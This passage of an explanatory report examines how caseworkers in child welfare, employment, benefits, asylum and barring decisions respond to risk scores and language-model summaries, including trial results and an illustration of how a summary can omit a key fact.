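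An earlier Swiss trial had the opposite problem, with caseworkers largely ignoring the predictions they were given. Stefanie Behncke, Markus Frölich and Michael Lechner reported in 2009 on a system that predicted how a jobseeker would fare under each available labour market programme and identified the one with the best predicted outcome. A random half of the caseworkers in the pilot offices received the predictions, but they remained completely free to choose the programme.

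### Why the results differ

| Place | Design | What workers saw | Effect on decisions | Effect on the people assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado trial county | Households randomised | Every child's score, with the highest emphasised, and the chance of removal | Same number of investigations, apparently of different children | 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries |
| Douglas County, Colorado | Teams randomised by day | Score on a dial and a graph of placement rates | Two changed decisions in the filmed meetings | Health records not used |
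| Western US county | Morning teams compared with afternoon teams | Score and coloured risk category | Slightly fewer low-risk and medium-risk reports screened in, fading over time | Conflicting results on repeat reports |
| Allegheny County | Before and after the launch | Highest score in the household, or a label | Smaller racial gaps | Unclear |
| Fribourg | Jobseekers randomised within each caseload | Predicted length of unemployment on a coloured scale | More early meetings for people with short predictions | Faster exits for the same people, none for those at high risk |
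| Earlier Swiss trial | Caseworkers randomised | Predicted result of each programme | Predictions largely ignored | Little scope for any effect |

The findings differ partly because the researchers measured different outcomes. If Grimon and Mills had looked only at how many children the teams screened in at each score, they would have concluded that the tool did almost nothing. They found the benefit in hospital records, which the western county's evaluators did not have. The small effects found there could therefore accompany a larger benefit to children or no benefit at all.

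The tools also differed in quality. Colorado's model ranked children reasonably well, but Fribourg's barely distinguished between jobseekers. Even if Fribourg's caseworkers had followed every prediction, they would have directed little extra help to the people who needed it.

Workplace routines may matter as much. Teams in the Colorado trial county saw the score before their discussion, so it could influence which questions they asked, whereas Douglas County's teams saw it after they had reached a view. The trial county's managers did not monitor whether anyone used the tool and attached no consequences to ignoring it. Fribourg's caseworkers worked under a performance index in which the number of days on benefits counted for half, so they could easily see a forecast of those days as a target.

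Chance could also explain the difference in results. The Colorado estimate is only about twice its standard error. If the true effect were exactly that size, only about half of trials this large would reach statistical significance, so a second trial could easily find no significant effect without contradicting the first.

### What a trial of explanations would need

All of these comparisons tested the effect of giving workers a score, and none varied the explanation shown with it. The Colorado result therefore does not show whether a list of factor contributions would have helped those teams further or distracted them.

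Grimon and Mills's trial doesn't establish that the number itself was responsible for the results. They acknowledge that seeing any score may have reminded teams to consider the family's history. A county could separate the effect of the number from that of a reminder by giving one group of teams a written reminder to review that history, a second group the score, and a third group the score with an explanation.

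If an explanation added half as much benefit as the score itself seems to have, such a trial would need about 26,000 children in the two groups that see a score to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it with the same hospital index. That is nearly eight times as many children as in the Colorado hospital sample. The trial county would take more than seven years to reach that number, so several counties with similar tools would have to run the trial together.

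## Summaries and answers written by language models

The trials in Colorado and Switzerland gave workers a prediction. Agencies now also give workers text from a language model, such as a summary of a case file, a draft note of a home visit or an answer about benefit rules. This text can affect a decision even when it recommends nothing, because a worker who relies on it knows only the facts it includes.

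These tools are spreading quickly in Britain. Magic Notes records meetings and drafts notes of them, and 85 councils use it, according to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*. Police forces will pilot automatic summaries of digital evidence, and the government hopes to extend them to all forces in 2027, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*.

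### From a case file to a paragraph

A tool that answers from documents usually splits the documents into passages and searches for those most relevant to a question, such as "What are the risks to this child?" The search often uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together. A language model then writes an answer from these passages. The tool links the statements in the answer to their sources, and the worker is supposed to check them. If the file is short, the tool can skip the search and give the model the whole file.

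The search can miss a page if the scan is poor or the writer used unexpected words. Research slides published by CELCIS report that language models had trouble identifying the relevant notes in Canadian child welfare files as cases became more complex. Omissions may therefore be most likely in the long files that workers most want summarized.

In the writing step, the model can invent a fact or change the emphasis. For example, it might turn a mother's statement that she has a glass of wine at weekends into "the mother disclosed alcohol use", which is defensible but much more alarming. The link attached to a sentence can also lead to a real passage that doesn't support it, perhaps because the passage is about another child with the same first name. A busy worker may assume that a sentence with a link is sound and never click on the link.

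### A true summary that omits the grandmother

Here is an invented file with four notes about a six-year-old boy.

| Date | Note in the file | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A teacher reports that he came to school hungry on four days in two weeks | Yes |
| 5 March | His mother says she lost her job in January | Yes |
| 9 March | A neighbour says he was alone for two hours after school | Yes |
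| 12 March | His grandmother has moved in, cooks for him and collects him from school | No |

The summary reads: "A teacher reported that the boy came to school hungry on four days in two weeks. His mother lost her job in January. A neighbour said he was alone for two hours after school." Every sentence is accurate, and every link leads to the right note. But a screening team would think the boy is still hungry and alone, when his grandmother may have solved both problems. The team might send an investigator to a family it would otherwise have offered voluntary help. A search for "risks" could easily miss the last note, because it describes a solution.

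Two measures separate these kinds of accuracy:

precision = statements the file supports / all statements in the summary = 3/3 = 100%

recall = important facts in the summary / all important facts in the file = 3/4 = 75%

Links let a worker check precision one sentence at a time, but they don't help with recall. To measure recall, someone has to read the whole file and decide which facts matter. Even then, a recall of 75 percent understates the problem here, because the missing fact changes the meaning of the other three.

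Essex County Council tried a practical version of this test. It checked the model's summaries of cases that auditors had already reviewed for omissions and inaccuracies by comparing them with summaries written by staff. The method takes little effort, but it can miss an omission if the staff summary left out the same fact.

### Links, marked gaps and the original record

Factor contributions don't work for summaries, because a summary has no single score to divide among a fixed list of factors. Researchers can estimate how much each word of the input influenced the output, but a worker needs to know whether a statement is true and whether anything is missing. The estimates can't reveal a note that the search missed, because that note was never part of the input. If the worker asked the model why it had left out the grandmother, the model would generate an answer that the worker would also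 have to check.

A link to the exact passage is more useful, provided it opens at the right paragraph and not at the start of a 60-page document. Nava Labs, the philanthropically funded arm of an American technology company, built a chatbot for caseworkers who help people claim benefits. It shows direct quotations from its sources beside each answer, according to Nava's *Assistive Chatbot*. If a question falls outside those sources, the chatbot replies that it doesn't know or links to the topic. Nava found that caseworkers also wanted a "last updated" date on every answer because they were afraid of giving clients outdated rules, which even an accurate quotation can contain.

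To help workers spot omissions, the tool could list the documents it did not read or use. In the example, a line such as "note of 12 March not used" would show the team where to look. In a file with hundreds of notes, the list might be too long to help, so workers also need an easy way to search the originals.

The probation service in England and Wales has improved its search tool. Staff used to search for "smoking" and then "cigarettes" to avoid missing anything, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Helping probation practitioners spend less time searching and more time supporting people* (2026). Since October 2025, the tool has recognised misspellings, acronyms and related words, so a search for "fire" is more likely to find "arson" too. Workers can still overlook something, but they read a colleague's own words.

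### A benefits chatbot with planned mistakes

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how caseworkers respond when a chatbot is wrong. The 125 participants worked for nonprofits in Los Angeles that help people apply for programmes such as food aid. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food aid, based on the kinds of error that official reviewers find in real cases. Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each. The researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong, and the chatbot's accuracy could range from 53 to 100 percent depending on the caseworker.

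Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49 percent of the answers right. Those with the least accurate chatbots (53 to 73 percent accurate) got 57 percent, those with middling ones (80 to 93 percent) got 73 percent, and those with the most accurate (96 to 100 percent) got 76 percent. The most accurate chatbots helped only slightly more than the middling ones because caseworkers often rejected correct suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it a bigger problem than mistaken trust.

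Wrong suggestions still did a lot of damage. The researchers compared answers to the 35 questions for which at least some participants saw a wrong suggestion:

| Difficulty | Number of questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot has to be before it helps. If a is the share of its suggestions that are correct, caseworkers' accuracy on easy questions is

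85.4a + 29.7(1 − a).

This exceeds the 75 percent that caseworkers managed alone only when a is above about 81 percent. The threshold is 56 percent for medium questions and 17 percent for hard ones. A mediocre chatbot can therefore help caseworkers with unfamiliar rules but make them worse at applying the rules they know.

The threshold for easy questions is uncertain because it is based on only four. The researchers also sorted questions by how well the group without suggestions had done, so luck probably explains part of that group's 75 percent. They chose the most plausible wrong suggestions they had, showed no citations and asked participants not to look anything up. Caseworkers with links might catch more mistakes, and the researchers are now studying whether they do.

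Participants could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where zero means no relationship. They reported following about 70 percent of suggestions, and the chatbot's quality did not significantly affect how often they agreed with it. An agency can't rely on caseworkers' impressions to identify a poor chatbot.

Nava's real chatbot answered 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but 76 percent when the researchers asked 89 of them as open-ended questions, which is closer to how a caseworker would ask. An accuracy of 76 percent is below the rough threshold for easy questions, although the chatbot may do better on easy questions than on others.

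Chen, Esposito and colleagues estimate in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, their summary for Nava, that the chatbot improves accuracy "by an average of 40%". This is a relative increase. Average accuracy in the experiment rose from 49 to 70 percent, which is 21 percentage points, or a little over 40 percent of the starting figure. The average also includes results from simulated chatbots, and more than half of the caseworkers who saw suggestions had a chatbot that was at least 96 percent accurate, which is better than Nava's own.

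Nava also ran a 14-week pilot of the real chatbot with 61 caseworkers. About 65 percent of those with access used it, asking an average of 14 questions each. Use declined over time. Some caseworkers checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the chatbot existed.

### Notes of visits and interviews

A tool that drafts notes can make errors at two stages, because one model transcribes speech and another summarises the transcript. Newcastle City Council discloses that its version of Magic Notes uses speech recognition from Deepgram, with OpenAI's Whisper as a fallback, and an OpenAI language model for the summaries.

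Coram (2025) reports that in a pilot in Kingston, London, the transcripts were more than 96 percent accurate and staff finished notes and assessments 50 to 60 percent faster. If accuracy was measured per word, a half-hour conversation of 4,500 words could still contain up to 180 mistakes. Most would be harmless, but a missing "not" could reverse what a parent said. The accuracy figure also covers only the transcripts, not the summaries, which the next worker to open the file will probably read instead.

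Workers report saving a lot of time. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* reports that practitioners in a 20-person pilot estimated they saved around 11 hours a week. The Alan Turing Institute's evaluation, which drew on 91 staff at three English councils, also includes reports of inaccuracies and unwarranted assumptions in the summaries, some of which took a long time to correct.

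In 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers and managers from 17 councils in England and Scotland (CASCAIDr, 2026). The interviewees disagreed about how accurate AI transcription tools were and who was responsible for checking them (Eichler, 2026, *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*). Some had caught serious mistakes, including false reports that a person had suicidal thoughts, according to the institute's Imogen Parker in *Scribe and prejudice* (Global Government Forum). Interviews can reveal only the mistakes that workers noticed, so nobody knows how many remain in the files.

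A social worker who was at the visit can at least compare the draft with what they remember. The tools seem less suited to people who say little. The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* reports that Kingston's evaluation found limitations for people with low verbal skills or reduced mental capacity. A microphone won't pick up that someone flinched when a relative came in, so the worker has to add that to the draft.

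Asylum officials have a harder task when they use a summary instead of rereading an interview transcript, which can exceed 50 pages. In a 2024 pilot, officials with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes less reviewing each transcript than a comparison group, a 32 percent reduction. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found no sign, in a small sample, that the quality of decisions changed.

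However, specialists had read every summary before officials in the pilot saw it and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. Without that check, about one summary in 11 would be faulty if the rate stayed the same. The designers had also left out references to the transcript to keep the tool simple, so some officials saved little time.

The tool went into full use in April 2026, according to the Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*. The campaign group cites a legal opinion, reported by EIN, that the Home Office's use of such tools may breach duties of fairness, data protection and equality.

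### Summaries of barring referrals

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. In October 2026 it published a transparency record for a tool that summarises referrals to those lists. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length.

The tool summarises the evidence in a referral, with a citation for each point. One model searches the documents, another captions images and a third writes the text. The summary appears when a caseworker first opens a case that arrived through the online portal. At this stage, called triage, the caseworker looks at the evidence and decides what to do with the referral. DBS says that caseworkers "still review the evidence and make all decisions as before".

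According to the record, DBS staff tested the tool on fabricated data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and then on about 140 real cases. But Illingworth found no published accuracy figure. Even if the tool had made no serious omissions in those 140 cases, the true rate of serious omissions could still be as high as 2 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval), or roughly 25 of the about 1,200 cases the triage team receives each month.

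DBS lists inaccuracies, omissions and over-reliance among the risks. Its automated checks test whether the text follows logically from the passages the search found and whether it adds anything unsupported. The summary that left out the grandmother would pass both, so catching such an omission depends on the human checks, which include training, quality sampling and a "mandatory review of source material".

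Illingworth doubts that telling people to rely less on a summary will work. But caseworkers may have time to read at least the shorter files in full, because 1,200 cases split among about 16 caseworkers is three or four a day each, or around two hours per case if they do nothing else. A summary saves little time if the caseworker reads everything anyway, so any pressure to show savings would discourage reading the file, which is the main protection against omissions. Parker makes a similar point about social work, where she wants councils to protect the time saved so that staff can use it for checking.

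Omissions are also hard to discover later. If DBS is minded to bar someone, it sends them the information it relies on and gives them eight weeks to respond, so they can correct false statements. No one receives this information when a caseworker closes a case at triage because of a missing page.

### Whether reading the summary first narrows discretion

A summary selects the details that a worker uses to make a discretionary decision, and whoever writes the model's instructions makes some of that selection. Magic Notes, for example, follows prompts that each council has agreed to. A worker who reads the summary first may then look in the file only for what it mentions.

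People summarised files long before language models existed, and the teams in Colorado's trial county do so in their meetings. A screener with only minutes for a report can't read everything, and a good summary might include an old placement that nobody would otherwise have found. A fair evaluation would compare language models' summaries with how workers read files now, which is often hurriedly and in part.

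Interviews are a poor way to find out whether summaries influence decisions. None of the asylum officials interviewed after the pilot felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but if a summary left out a fact and they never saw it, they couldn't have reported how the omission affected them.

An agency could test how summaries affect workers' reading and decisions by using closed cases and summaries from which researchers have removed one important fact. It would randomly assign workers to read the file alone, the summary before the file, or the file before the summary. The researchers would record which documents each worker opened, what they decided and whether they mentioned the missing fact. They would need about 80 decisions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 60 percent in the share who mention it, and more if each worker decides several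 cases.

The summary has narrowed what workers are able to judge if those who read it first open fewer documents and miss the grandmother. If they still find her, it has saved them time. More similar decisions would not be enough to show that the summary had narrowed discretion, because workers might be agreeing on a better answer.
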